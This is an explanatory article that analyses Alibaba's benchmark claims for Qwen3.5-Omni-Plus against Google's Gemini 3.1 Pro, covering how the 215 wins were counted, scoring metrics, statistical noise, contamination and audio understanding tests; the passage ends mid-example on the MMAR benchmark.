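# Qwen3.5-Omni benchmark results against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro

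## Which two models were compared, and how are such tests scored?

Qwen3.5-Omni is an omnimodal AI model, which means it takes in text, images, audio and video and can answer in text or speech. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, released it on 30 March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen team published the model's scores on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) and compared them mainly with those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

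Alibaba says the largest version of Qwen3.5-Omni, Plus, set the state of the art on 215 audio and audio-visual tasks, most of them translation or speech recognition in one particular language. It also says Plus beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on audio and matched it on video with sound.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) makes a narrower and a broader claim about audio. According to the abstract, Plus surpasses Gemini "in key audio tasks". The introduction extends the lead to general audio understanding, reasoning, recognition, translation and dialogue, which needs much more evidence. The broader claim is the one that appeared in the press, for instance in The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*.

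Alibaba claimed only that Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on video with sound, but some outlets, such as the Japanese news site Gigazine, reported that it was ahead. Alibaba's launch charts, which The Decoder reproduced, don't clearly support that claim. Plus scored higher on three of the five audio-visual benchmarks in the charts, and Gemini scored higher on two.

"State of the art" means the best known score on a benchmark, so it depends on which rivals one counts. In the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the results for audio understanding, dialogue, translation and speech recognition include only one model from outside Alibaba, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no specialised transcription or translation systems. A state-of-the-art result there means, in practice, a better score than Gemini's.

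### Qwen3.5-Omni

Qwen3.5-Omni comes in three sizes: Plus, Flash and Light. The Qwen team reports scores for Plus and the smaller Flash, but claims the 215 results only for Plus. Flash often scores well below Plus, so a headline about "Qwen3.5-Omni" may not apply to the cheaper Flash.

Qwen3.5-Omni consists of two linked networks, the Thinker, which processes the input and writes text, and the Talker, which turns that text into speech. The Talker also receives the Thinker's internal representations of the input and the conversation so far, which lets it adjust tone, loudness and emotion to the context. Both are mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters (the numbers learned in training) for any given piece of input. The whole system has hundreds of billions of parameters.

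Recordings reach the Thinker as tokens, the small units that such models process and generate. An audio encoder produces one token for every 160 milliseconds of sound, or 6.25 a second, so an hour of speech takes up 22,500 tokens and ten hours take up 225,000. The model's context, the amount of material it can handle at once, is 256,000 tokens, which explains why Alibaba gives its limit as a little over ten hours of audio. Video fills the context much faster, and the stated limit is a little over 400 seconds (about seven minutes) of 720p footage at one frame per second.

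For video with sound, the system interleaves picture tokens with audio tokens and puts a written timestamp, in seconds, before each segment. The Qwen team had previously encoded time only in each token's numerical position, but found that this worked poorly on long videos because the position numbers became large and sparse. The timestamps lengthen the input slightly but help the model connect a sound with what was on screen at that moment, as many audio-visual questions require.

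In live conversation, the Talker can skip words, mispronounce them or garble numbers because text and speech break into tokens at different rates. The team addresses this with ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment), which puts text and speech tokens into one stream and limits the ratio of speech to text tokens throughout. For example, if a reply has 100 text tokens and 300 speech tokens, the number of speech tokens at any point in the stream can be at most three times the number of text tokens so far.

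Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-Omni on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material. Audio made up an unusually large share of the main training stage, accounting for 1.99 trillion of roughly four trillion tokens, compared with 0.92 trillion for text. The audio encoder was trained separately on 40 million hours of recordings, paired with text generated by Qwen3-ASR, an Alibaba speech recogniser.

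The Qwen team noticed that the model answered spoken questions worse than typed ones. A later stage of training, directly relevant to the conversation tests, aimed to narrow this gap. The team had the model answer the typed version of a question, then trained it to give the same answer to the spoken version.

Plus and Flash are both instruct models, which answer directly without first writing out long reasoning. Customers reach them through an API, which lets their own software send requests to Alibaba's servers. At launch, Alibaba had not published the weights, the learned parameters others would need to run the model themselves, though it had done so for the predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, as The Decoder pointed out. Outsiders can still test the model but cannot keep a fixed copy of it, so a later test may not reach exactly the system that Alibaba measured in March. It is also no longer Alibaba's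 newest omnimodal model. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026) covered a successor in September.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026). Google released the model in preview to developers, businesses and Gemini app users while working towards general availability. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and a context window of up to one million tokens, about four times that of Qwen3.5-Omni.

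Gemini 3.1 Pro outputs only text, so it has no counterpart to Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker. Google's developer specifications, *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*, list both audio generation and the Live API, Google's interface for real-time conversation, as unsupported. Google's speaking model is a separate product, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, whose model card Google DeepMind (2026) published on 26 March, four days before Alibaba's launch. It accepts the same kinds of input and answers in audio and text, with a context of 128,000 tokens. Alibaba's comparison of Qwen3.5-Omni with Gemini 3.1 Pro on spoken dialogue therefore compares written answers to spoken questions.

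Gemini 3.1 Pro is a thinking model, which means it writes out reasoning before it answers. Users cannot turn this off, but they can set the thinking level to low, medium or high. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists high as the default. Any test of the two models therefore compares Qwen3.5-Omni, which answers directly, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasons first at whatever level the tester chose.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was still the natural rival for audio and video in March 2026. It accepted all four kinds of input that Qwen3.5-Omni accepts, Google described it as its most advanced model for complex tasks, and it was less than six weeks old. Google's model card gives results for reasoning, coding, tool use, images and long documents, but includes no audio or video benchmark. Alibaba ran the tests of both models itself.

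### How the scores work

Many of the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and the score is accuracy, the percentage of questions the model gets right. Random guessing among four options gives about 25%, so a score of 50% is less impressive than it looks.

Small differences in accuracy can be due to chance. If a model has a true accuracy of p and a test has n questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in the score) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model at 80% on 1,000 questions, this is about 1.3 percentage points. A one-point lead on such a test is ten questions, and another 1,000 questions of the same kind could easily reverse it. Because both models answer the same questions, the gap between them usually varies less than this formula would give, but calculating how much less requires the results for each question as well as the two percentages.

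For automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns recorded speech into text in the same language, the usual measure is the word error rate, or WER. Here lower is better. The scorer lines up the model's transcript with a correct one, counts the wrong words (S), missing words (D) and added words (I), and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Take a correct transcript of ten words, "Please send the signed contract to our office by Friday":

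| Correct | Please | send | the | signed | contract | to | our | office | by | – | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Please | send | the | sign | contract | to | – | office | by | this | Friday |
| Error | | | | wrong | | | missing | | | added | |

The transcript has three errors and the correct version has ten words, so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. Every error counts the same, so writing "sign" for "signed" raises the WER as much as writing "Monday" for "Friday", even though only the second mistake could make someone miss a deadline.

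WER can go above 100% because added words count as errors. Alibaba also used it to check synthetic speech, by transcribing the speech with recognition software and comparing the transcript with the text the system was supposed to read. In one of these tests, the speech company ElevenLabs scored 114.8% on Thai.

Spelling and formatting also affect the error rate. A transcript with "10" where the reference has "ten" contains an error unless the scorer first converts both texts to a common format. Chinese can be written in traditional or simplified characters, so a transcript that looks perfect to a reader can still fail to match the reference. For MIR-1K, a test of sung Chinese, the Qwen team notes that it converted transcripts to simplified characters. A high error rate can therefore reflect poor recognition, different writing conventions, or both.

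Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a word count depends on where the scorer divides the text. Researchers normally use the character error rate instead, which applies the word error rate (WER) formula to characters. If the correct text is 今天天气很好 ("the weather is nice today") and the model writes 今天天汽很好, it has replaced one of six characters with another that sounds the same, so the rate is 1/6, or about 17%. The Qwen team labels all its speech recognition scores WER, including those for Chinese, but given the usual practice, the Chinese figures are most likely character error rates.

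Speech-to-text translation (S2TT) turns recorded speech in one language into text in another. It needs a different measure because a sentence can have many good translations. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The score depends on how many of the translation's short word sequences, usually one to four words long, also appear in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. A correct translation in different words can score poorly, and scores for different target languages are not directly comparable. The Qwen team does not name the measure in its table of translation results, but the averages of roughly 27 to 35 would be typical of BLEU, which is also the common choice for this kind of test.

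Some tasks, such as replying in a conversation or reporting the result of a long search, have no single correct answer to match. Benchmarks for these tasks often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's free-form answers. The judge typically receives the question, the answer and either a reference solution or a list of criteria, then marks the answer right or wrong or scores it on a scale. The Qwen team used DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the judge for OmniGAIA, which tests whether a model can use tools to solve problems that involve sound and pictures.

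Judge models can grade thousands of open answers cheaply, but they may score long or confident answers too highly, and two judges may give the same answer different scores. The scores of two models are comparable only if the same judge graded both with the same instructions, and even then a small lead may reflect the judge's biases.

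## What are the 215 results?

Of the 215 results, 199 (93%) are each for a single language or language pair, such as recognising Thai speech or translating spoken English into Polish. All 199 come from FLEURS, a dataset of recordings of the same sentences in many languages. The other 16 are each for a whole benchmark, such as a set of questions about music.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists the categories but not the number of results in each. According to the launch figures reported by The Decoder, 156 of the results are for translation and 43 are for speech recognition in particular languages. The other 16 are whole benchmarks, with eight for speech recognition, five for other audio tasks and three for video with sound. Neither source lists the individual results, but the scores in the technical report are enough to work out nearly all of them. The scores also show how many comparisons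 Plus did not win.

According to the abstract, Plus "achieves SOTA results across 215" subtasks and benchmarks. That figure is the number of wins, not the number of tests. The Qwen team published about 315 comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same categories, so Plus led in about 68% of them.

| Category | Results claimed | Comparisons published | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-visual benchmarks | 3 | 8 | 38% |
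| Audio benchmarks | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Speech recognition benchmarks | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Translation, by language pair | 156 | 230 | 68% |
| Speech recognition, by language | 43 | 60 | 72% |
| Total | 215 | 315 | 68% |

The first column is Alibaba's. The second is a reconstruction, and the rest of this section explains how it works.

### The 16 benchmarks

The claimed numbers match the benchmarks on which Plus scored better than Gemini 3.1 Pro:

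| Category | Plus led | Plus did not lead |
|---|---|---|
| Audio-visual | DailyOmni, Qualcomm IVD, Omni-Cloze | WorldSense, AVUT, AV-SpeakerBench, VideoMME, OmniGAIA |
| Audio | MMAU, MMSU, RUL-MuchoMusic, SongFormBench, VoiceBench | MMAR, URO-Bench-pro, SpeechRole, WildSpeech-Bench |
| Speech recognition | FLEURS (average of 60 languages), Common Voice (Chinese), Common Voice (English), LibriSpeech, WenetSpeech, KeSpeech, MIR-1K, Opencpop | None |

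The three audio-visual benchmarks are DailyOmni, which has questions about everyday videos; Qualcomm IVD, which has spoken questions about what a camera is showing; and Omni-Cloze, which tests detailed descriptions of video with sound. Besides the five audio-visual benchmarks in the launch charts, the technical report has three more, AV-SpeakerBench, VideoMME and OmniGAIA, and Gemini won all three.

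The audio group is the least certain part of the reconstruction. SongFormBench, which tests whether a model can divide songs into sections such as verse and chorus, has two parts, and Plus beat Gemini on both. If Alibaba counted the parts separately and left out VoiceBench, a test of voice assistants, the audio group would also total five. VoiceBench probably belongs in the group, because the Qwen team describes the 215 results as covering "interaction" as well as understanding and reasoning. URO-Bench-pro, another conversation test, has three parts, and Plus led on two. Alibaba apparently did not count this as a win, since that would have brought the audio group to six.

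Plus wins all eight speech recognition benchmarks, but five consist entirely of Mandarin, Cantonese or other Chinese speech and song. Two are in English. The eighth is the average error rate over 60 FLEURS languages, which also supply the 43 language-specific results. FLEURS recognition therefore appears twice in the total, and FLEURS accounts for 200 of the 215 results.

### The translation results

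The Qwen team tested translation between each of 59 languages and English or Chinese. Since a language isn't paired with itself, there are 58 pairs into Chinese and 58 into English, or 116 in total. Alibaba claimed 156 wins, so its count must also include translation out of English and Chinese.

The appendix of the technical report confirms this. It has results for four directions: out of English, out of Chinese, into English and into Chinese. Each covers 58 languages, for a total of 232 results. English to Chinese and Chinese to English each appear under two directions, so there are 230 distinct pairs. Plus had the higher score in about 156 of them, which matches the claim. Gemini won most of the rest, and a few were ties.

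The wins are very unevenly spread over the four directions:

| Direction | Share of languages in which Plus beat Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| Out of Chinese | 97% |
| Out of English | Just over 80% |
| Into English | Just under 60% |
| Into Chinese | 36% |

Plus therefore beat Gemini in almost every language when translating Chinese speech into text in another language, but trailed in most languages when translating speech into Chinese text. With Swahili, for example, Gemini won when translating Swahili speech into English or Chinese, and Plus won when translating English or Chinese speech into Swahili.

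The same results can look better or worse depending on what is counted. The main table of audio results has three translation averages, one for Chinese in both directions, one for English in both directions and one for everything together. Plus leads on all three. When each of the four directions is averaged separately, Plus leads on two and Gemini leads on the other two by half a point or less. Plus leads on 68% of the individual language pairs. Alibaba counts language pairs in its total, which adds far more wins than counting averages could.

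### The recognition results

The 43 language-specific recognition results come from the 60 FLEURS languages in the appendix. Plus had the lower error rate in 42 of the 60 languages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lower rate in 17. They tied in Belarusian, at least to the one decimal place that the Qwen team published. Counting that tie as a win for Plus gives 43.

Every language counts equally in this total, however many people speak it. Gemini's 17 include English, Arabic and Hindi, and each counts as much as Asturian, a small language of northern Spain in which Plus was well ahead.

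Qwen's Flash model would have had a much lower total. It beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 12 of the 60 languages, though Google's smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, is a closer match for it.

### What "state of the art" means here

The reconstruction also suggests which models Alibaba saw as rivals. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only outside model in the main tables, but the appendix adds Gemini 3 Flash and, for speech recognition, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe.

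Plus made fewer errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro in Mandarin and Urdu, but GPT-4o-Transcribe made fewer than Plus in both. If Alibaba had counted only the languages in which Plus beat every model in the table, it could have claimed at most 41. The figure of 43 is possible only if Alibaba compared Plus with Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

Opencpop, a test of sung Chinese, supports the same reading. Plus had an error rate of 1.49%, compared with 1.11% for Flash, so Plus was not even the best Qwen3.5-Omni model. Opencpop must still be one of the eight speech recognition benchmarks, because the main table has only eight. "State of the art" in the 215 results therefore most likely means "at least as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro".

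### Could the lead be luck?

A model that leads on 156 of 230 pairs might simply have been lucky on many close ones. One way to check is to suppose that the two models are equally good and that each pair is a coin flip. Plus would then win 115 pairs on average, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of wins typically varies by chance, would be

√(230 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.6

The number of wins is 41 above the average, or 5.4 standard deviations. With independent coin flips, the probability of a result that high is less than one in ten million.

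But the pairs are not independent. All 58 translations out of Chinese start from recordings of the same Chinese sentences, so a model that mishears one recording will probably lose points in many of the 58 languages. Luck on a few sentences can therefore shift dozens of results together.

Even a weak connection of this kind matters a great deal with so many pairs. If r is the average correlation between the results of two pairs, the standard deviation becomes

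√(230 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 + 229r))

With a correlation of only 0.02, the standard deviation rises from 7.6 to about 18 and the lead shrinks to 2.3 standard deviations, which would still be unlikely by chance. With a correlation of 0.05, the lead would be only 1.5 standard deviations, which is weak evidence. The published scores are averages over many sentences, so they aren't enough to calculate the true correlation.

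Only about 20 of Plus's 156 wins were by less than half a BLEU point. Without the pairs that either model won by so little, Plus still leads in about 70% of the rest. Its overall advantage is therefore probably real, but it comes mainly from translation out of English and Chinese. Plus's win rate ranges from 97% in one translation direction to 36% in another, so it is inaccurate to treat Plus as having the same odds of winning every pair.

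For recognition, two equally good models would each win 30 of the 60 languages on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. Plus won 43, which is 3.4 standard deviations above average and would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The coin-flip calculation is more trustworthy here because each language has its own recordings, so a misheard recording affects only one result.

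### How Alibaba counted before

Alibaba used a different method for the previous model, Qwen3-Omni, in September 2025. It tested the model on 36 audio and audio-visual benchmarks and gave that number along with the wins. Qwen3-Omni was the best of all the models compared on 22 of the 36, or 61%, and the best open-source model on 32. (The Decoder mentions only the 32, without saying that it leaves out closed models such as Google's.)

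The closest equivalent for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus is 16 wins out of 25 benchmarks, or 64%. The jump from 22 results to 215 comes almost entirely from counting each language and language pair separately, so it is weak evidence of progress from one model to the next.

Even the two percentages are only roughly comparable, because the benchmarks and the rivals changed. To be best overall in 2025, Qwen3-Omni had to beat rivals that included Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro and two specialised speech recognition systems, GPT-4o-Transcribe and ByteDance's Seed-ASR.

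## Under what conditions were the models tested?

Alibaba disclosed little about how it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* has no section on test settings, only short notes under the results tables. Its appendix adds scores for individual languages but almost nothing about method. Some of the missing settings could shift a score by more than the one or two points that separate the models on many benchmarks.

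### What Alibaba disclosed

The Qwen team doesn't state outright that it ran Gemini itself. Its notes imply it, because they describe prompts and grading for whole benchmarks. These are the main settings the team gives:

| Benchmark | Disclosed setting |
|---|---|
| SongFormBench | One shared prompt, with a fixed time format and a closed list of section labels |
| URO-Bench-pro | Oral conversation score based on three tasks: speaking style in English, speaking style in Chinese, and multilingual conversation |
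| FLEURS translation | 59 languages, without Afrikaans, which the translation test set doesn't cover |
| FLEURS recognition | Character error rate for some languages, word error rate for the rest |
| MIR-1K | Vocals only, with transcripts converted to simplified Chinese |
| VideoMME | Video with its soundtrack |
| OmniGAIA | No thinking prompt, no required answer format, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge |

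The SongFormBench prompt specified subtitle-style times and labels from the benchmark's own list. The list kept a model from losing points just for writing "refrain" where the answer key had "chorus".

The OmniGAIA settings may have lowered Plus's score more than Gemini's. A thinking prompt asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. Gemini does this without one, but Plus is an instruct model and may need the prompt to work through a long problem.

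The team identified Gemini 3.1 Pro only by name but was much more precise about its speech synthesis tests. For those, it named the version and voice of each commercial rival, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview TTS with the voice "Achernar", and said that it had used the official APIs in March 2026.

Most of the Gemini tests must date from the few weeks between the two models' launches. The exact version is harder to determine because Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists the model as "gemini-3.1-pro-preview", and companies sometimes update preview models without changing the name. An update could have raised or lowered Gemini's scores.

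### How thinking affects the scores

The most important unreported setting is probably Gemini's thinking level. If Alibaba kept the default, it tested Gemini at high. A lower level would probably have reduced Gemini's scores on hard questions.

More thinking doesn't always help with audio, however. Xu, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, tested an instruct version and a thinking version of the same 30-billion-parameter model, the predecessor of Qwen3.5-Omni:

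| Test | Instruct | Thinking | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBench (voice assistants) | 85.5 | 88.8 | Thinking |
| MMSU (understanding speech) | 69.0 | 70.2 | Thinking |
| MMAU (speech, sounds and music) | 77.5 | 75.4 | Instruct |
| RUL-MuchoMusic (music) | 52.0 | 48.3 | Instruct |
| LibriSpeech, clean recordings (WER) | 1.22% | 2.22% | Instruct |
| LibriSpeech, harder recordings (WER) | 2.48% | 4.38% | Instruct |
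| FLEURS, 19 languages (WER) | 5.33% | 8.63% | Instruct |
| FLEURS, English into other languages (BLEU) | 37.5 | 36.2 | Instruct |
| FLEURS, other languages into Chinese (BLEU) | 33.1 | 34.5 | Thinking |

The gain on VoiceBench came mostly from questions that require knowledge or reasoning. Thinking raised the score on one set of spoken exam questions from 68.1 to 83.0, but the score fell slightly on WildVoice, another part of VoiceBench. Xu and colleagues concluded that reasoning doesn't improve tasks that mainly involve perception, such as transcription, and may make the model more likely to hallucinate.

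If Gemini behaves the same way, thinking helped it on reasoning questions and hurt it on transcription. Alibaba's results are roughly consistent with this, since Gemini leads on MMAR, a test of deep reasoning about audio, and loses all eight speech recognition benchmarks. But the evidence is indirect, because it comes from two separately trained versions of a different company's model. Running Gemini at low and high thinking levels on the same recordings would be a much better test.

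Comparing Plus with a thinking model is still reasonable, since customers can't buy Gemini 3.1 Pro without thinking. But accuracy scores don't measure response time, and Gemini can take much longer to start its answer at the high thinking level.

### Prompts, formats and other settings

SongFormBench is the only benchmark whose prompt the Qwen team describes in any detail. Developers usually know which wording suits their own model, so an undisclosed prompt is more likely to favour Plus, even if the team gave both models the same one.

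The prompt's wording matters a lot in transcription. If a model transcribes a ten-word sentence perfectly but first writes "Here is the transcript", the four extra words make the error rate 40% unless the scorer removes them. A general-purpose assistant may also drop an "um" or tidy up a speaker's grammar, which many readers would prefer but which counts as an error. Plus is probably less prone to this because its audio encoder learned from a speech recogniser's transcripts, so a vague prompt would probably hurt Gemini more.

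Text normalisation, which converts both transcripts to a common format before scoring, could reduce the problem. The team mentions only one such step, the conversion to simplified Chinese for MIR-1K, and doesn't explain how it treated numbers, abbreviations or alternative spellings in the other recognition tests. Incomplete normalisation favours whichever model writes in the style of the reference transcripts, which gives an advantage to a model trained on similar transcripts.

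The team also doesn't give the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Testers often lower it to get more repeatable answers. Google strongly recommends keeping Gemini 3 models at the default of 1.0, because lower values can cause looping or worse answers. If Alibaba tested both models at a low temperature, Gemini may have been at a disadvantage.

Gemini also has a resolution setting for video. The low and medium levels use up to 70 tokens per frame, and the high level uses up to 280. Google recommends the high level only for videos with dense text or small details, so a lower setting could have lowered Gemini's scores on questions about a sign or a document on screen. The technical report also omits the number of frames each model received.

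### How much of a lead could be chance?

The technical report gives no error margins for its accuracy scores, but the standard error formula provides a rough estimate. A model scoring 82% on 1,000 questions would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. If two such models took separate tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(1.2² + 1.2²), or about 1.7 points. By the usual standard, a lead must be about twice its standard error, or roughly 3.4 points here, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

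Testing both models on the same questions usually narrows the margin of error. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap between their scores. If both models scored 82% and their errors were unrelated, they would split in this way on about 300 of 1,000 questions, and the standard error of the difference would be √300/1,000, or 1.7 points. If they split on only 150, it would be √150/1,000, or 1.2 points.

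The general formula, given by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. The technical report doesn't give the data needed to calculate r. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a useful rule of thumb. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single model, which corresponds to r = 0.5 for two equally accurate models. On a test of 1,000 questions, a lead at this level of accuracy would then have to be about 2.4 points to be convincing. With 5,000 questions, about 1.1 points would be enough.

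These margins are too narrow if the questions come in groups. Several questions about one video aren't fully independent, because a model that misunderstands the video may get all of them wrong. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

The number of runs also affects how reliable a comparison is. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents a statistics library for model tests, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Wang found that variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise to a comparison than the choice of questions does. Averaging several runs can therefore greatly reduce the noise. In a simple example from Miller, averaging two runs instead of using one cuts the variance (the square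 of the standard error) by a third, and averaging four halves it.

Extra runs can also introduce bias if a developer publishes only the best result. There is no evidence that the Qwen team did this. But developers normally test their own model many times during training and may choose the version that scores best, which gives it a small advantage over a rival model tested once.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

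A model can score well partly from memory if its training data included test items or close variants of them, a problem called contamination. The Qwen team hasn't published its 100 million hours of training material or mentioned searching it for benchmark items. Google hasn't published Gemini's training data either, so contamination could have raised both models' scores.

Older speech benchmarks are particularly exposed to contamination. LibriSpeech, for example, consists of readings from public domain books, whose text is all over the internet. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* that a substantial part of the LibriSpeech and Common Voice test sets appears in public collections of training text. They compared speech recognisers built on language models with and without this contamination. The contaminated ones gave much higher probabilities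 to sentences they had seen, but their error rates were only slightly different. Contaminated text alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large lead in transcription. The experiment didn't measure the effect of training on the test recordings themselves, which could be bigger.

Training on recordings similar to the test items may matter more than training on the items themselves. WenetSpeech is a corpus of more than 10,000 hours of Mandarin, most of it meant for training, and it also includes the test recordings. Training on the rest of the corpus is legitimate and common, but it teaches a model the accents, recording conditions and spelling conventions of the test. The Qwen team doesn't say whether it used this data. If it did and Google didn't, Plus would have an advantage that might not carry over to other Mandarin recordings.

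Contamination is more likely to favour Plus on newer benchmarks. Google gives January 2025 as Gemini 3.1 Pro's knowledge cutoff, and seven of the eight audio-visual benchmarks appeared after that. The technical report gives no cutoff for Qwen3.5-Omni, which may have been trained on more recent data. Plus trails on the two newest benchmarks, AV-SpeakerBench (December 2025) and OmniGAIA (February 2026), which would fit contamination on earlier ones. But this is weak evidence, because Plus also trails on VideoMME, which dates from 2024.

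Developers who helped create a benchmark would also understand better than most what it rewards. Jin Xu, Yunfei Chu, Ziyang Ma and Ruiyang Xu, all core contributors to Qwen3.5-Omni, co-wrote the paper that introduced Omni-Cloze, on which Plus leads. But this knowledge doesn't guarantee a win, since Gemini leads on MMAR, which Ziyang Ma and Ruiyang Xu also worked on.

### What can outsiders check?

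Anyone with access to both APIs can rerun the public benchmarks, and several research groups have done so with some of them. They can test Gemini at each thinking level, use the same published prompt and normalisation for both models, and repeat the test to measure the variation between runs. If they save the answers to each question, they can also calculate the standard error of the difference directly.

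No one can exactly replicate Alibaba's tests without the missing prompts and settings. If a new test produces a different score, it may be hard to tell whether the cause is the prompt, the scoring, chance or a change to one of the models. Publishing Qwen3.5-Omni's weights would let testers rule out a change to that model. Alibaba could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty by releasing both models' answers from the original tests, so that others could score them under their own rules.

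Contamination is harder for outside researchers to investigate because neither company has published its training data. The best alternative is to test both models on recordings and questions made after both finished training. Tseng and colleagues likewise recommend testing speech systems on data they have not seen.

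## Which model understands speech, sounds and music better?

In Alibaba's tests, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus understands music much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gemini is better at questions that require several steps of reasoning about a recording. Qwen has a small lead on general questions about speech and sounds, though part of that lead could be chance.

The Qwen team used five tests of audio understanding. Four are multiple-choice and scored by accuracy:

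| Test | Subject | Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus | Plus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | Speech, sounds and music | 10,000, or 1,000 in a short version | 81.1 | 82.2 | +1.1 |
| MMSU | Speech | 5,000 | 81.3 | 82.8 | +1.5 |
| MMAR | Multi-step reasoning about audio | 1,000 | 83.7 | 80.0 | −3.7 |
| RUL-MuchoMusic | Music | 1,187 | 59.6 | 72.4 | +12.8 |

The fifth test, SongFormBench, measures how well models divide songs into sections. Plus leads on all six scores, by 5.5 to 26.1 points.

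The smaller Flash model has the same strengths and weaknesses. It beats Gemini on every music score, though by only 0.9 points on RUL-MuchoMusic. It trails slightly on MMAU and by more than nine points on both MMSU and MMAR. Since even Flash does well on music, the advantage probably comes more from Alibaba's training than from the size of Plus.

### General questions about audio: MMAU and MMSU

A team led from the University of Maryland created MMAU (Massive Multi-Task Audio Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark). Its recordings average about ten seconds. The questions test 27 skills, such as identifying each speaker's role in a conversation, noticing a change of emotion, or following the order of events in a series of sounds (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024, *MMAU*). Experts wrote the questions and correct answers, and GPT-4 generated extra wrong options.

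Software scores the test by matching the model's reply to one of the options. Some models favour an option because of its position, so Sakshi and colleagues asked each question with the options in five different orders and took the most common choice. They also tried several prompts and reported each model's best result. The Qwen team doesn't mention either step in its notes on the audio results.

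It's also unclear from the notes which part of MMAU the team used. The benchmark has a main test of 9,000 questions and a "test-mini" of 1,000 with the same mix of tasks. The team probably used test-mini, since many researchers do so to save time and money. *AudioRSI* (2026) and *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) both use it, although *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) reports results for both parts.

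Whether the 1.1-point lead is likely to be luck depends on the test set. On test-mini, the lead is 11 questions. Its standard error is about 1.2 points, by the rule of thumb for two models on the same questions, so the lead could easily be luck. On the main test, the lead would be about 99 questions with a standard error of 0.4 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation.

Gemini's thinking could also account for the gap, since thinking lowered Qwen3-Omni's MMAU score by 2.1 points. If it lowers Gemini's score as much, Gemini might have matched or slightly beaten Plus at a lower thinking level.

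MMAU has also had problems with its questions. The May 2025 version revised about 25% of the questions and answers and about 5% of the audio files in response to feedback, according to the project page. The stated aim was to improve clarity and quality, so not every revised item was wrong. Sakshi and colleagues had already found some annotation errors when they examined 500 responses, but mishearing was much more common, causing 55% of the errors by Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio-Instruct and 64% of those by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

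Alibaba most likely used the revised version of MMAU, which had been available for about ten months. The comparison between the two models is fair as long as both were tested on the same version. Comparing Plus with people is less reliable, because the human testers, who also scored 82.2%, took the original test-mini. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best audio model in the original study, scored only 54.9% on test-mini, so progress has been fast, and MMAU may no longer separate the strongest models well.

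*MMSU* (Wang, Li and colleagues, Chinese University of Hong Kong, 2025) tests only speech, using 5,000 four-option questions across 47 tasks. Many of the tasks depend on how a speaker says something as well as on the words. They include detecting sarcasm, telling apart words that sound nearly alike, explaining puns, and noticing stress or a pause. Stress can change what a sentence implies. For example, "I didn't take *your* book" suggests that the speaker may have taken someone else's.

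Plus leads by 1.5 points on MMSU, or about 75 questions. This lead is nearly three times its standard error of 0.54 points, so it is probably real, but it is small in practice. Both models score far above the best result in the original study, 60.7%, but still well below the human score of 89.7%.

About half of MMSU tests perception and the rest tests reasoning. People scored higher on perception (91.2%) than on reasoning (86.8%), while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored much lower on perception (46.1%) than on reasoning (76.2%). Alibaba published only overall scores, so it is unclear whether Plus's lead comes from better perception or better reasoning.

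### Multi-step reasoning: MMAR

A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University built *MMAR* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) to test deeper reasoning than earlier audio benchmarks required. They wrote 1,000 questions about internet video clips that average about 20 seconds and often mix speech, music and other sounds.

In one question, the model has to estimate the depth of a well from the time between dropping an object and hearing it land. The recording gives a total of eight seconds, which includes both the fall (T₁) and the time the sound takes to travel back up (T₂). If g is the acceleration due to gravity and v is the speed of sound, the depth is

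½gT₁² = vT₂, where T₁ + T₂ = 8

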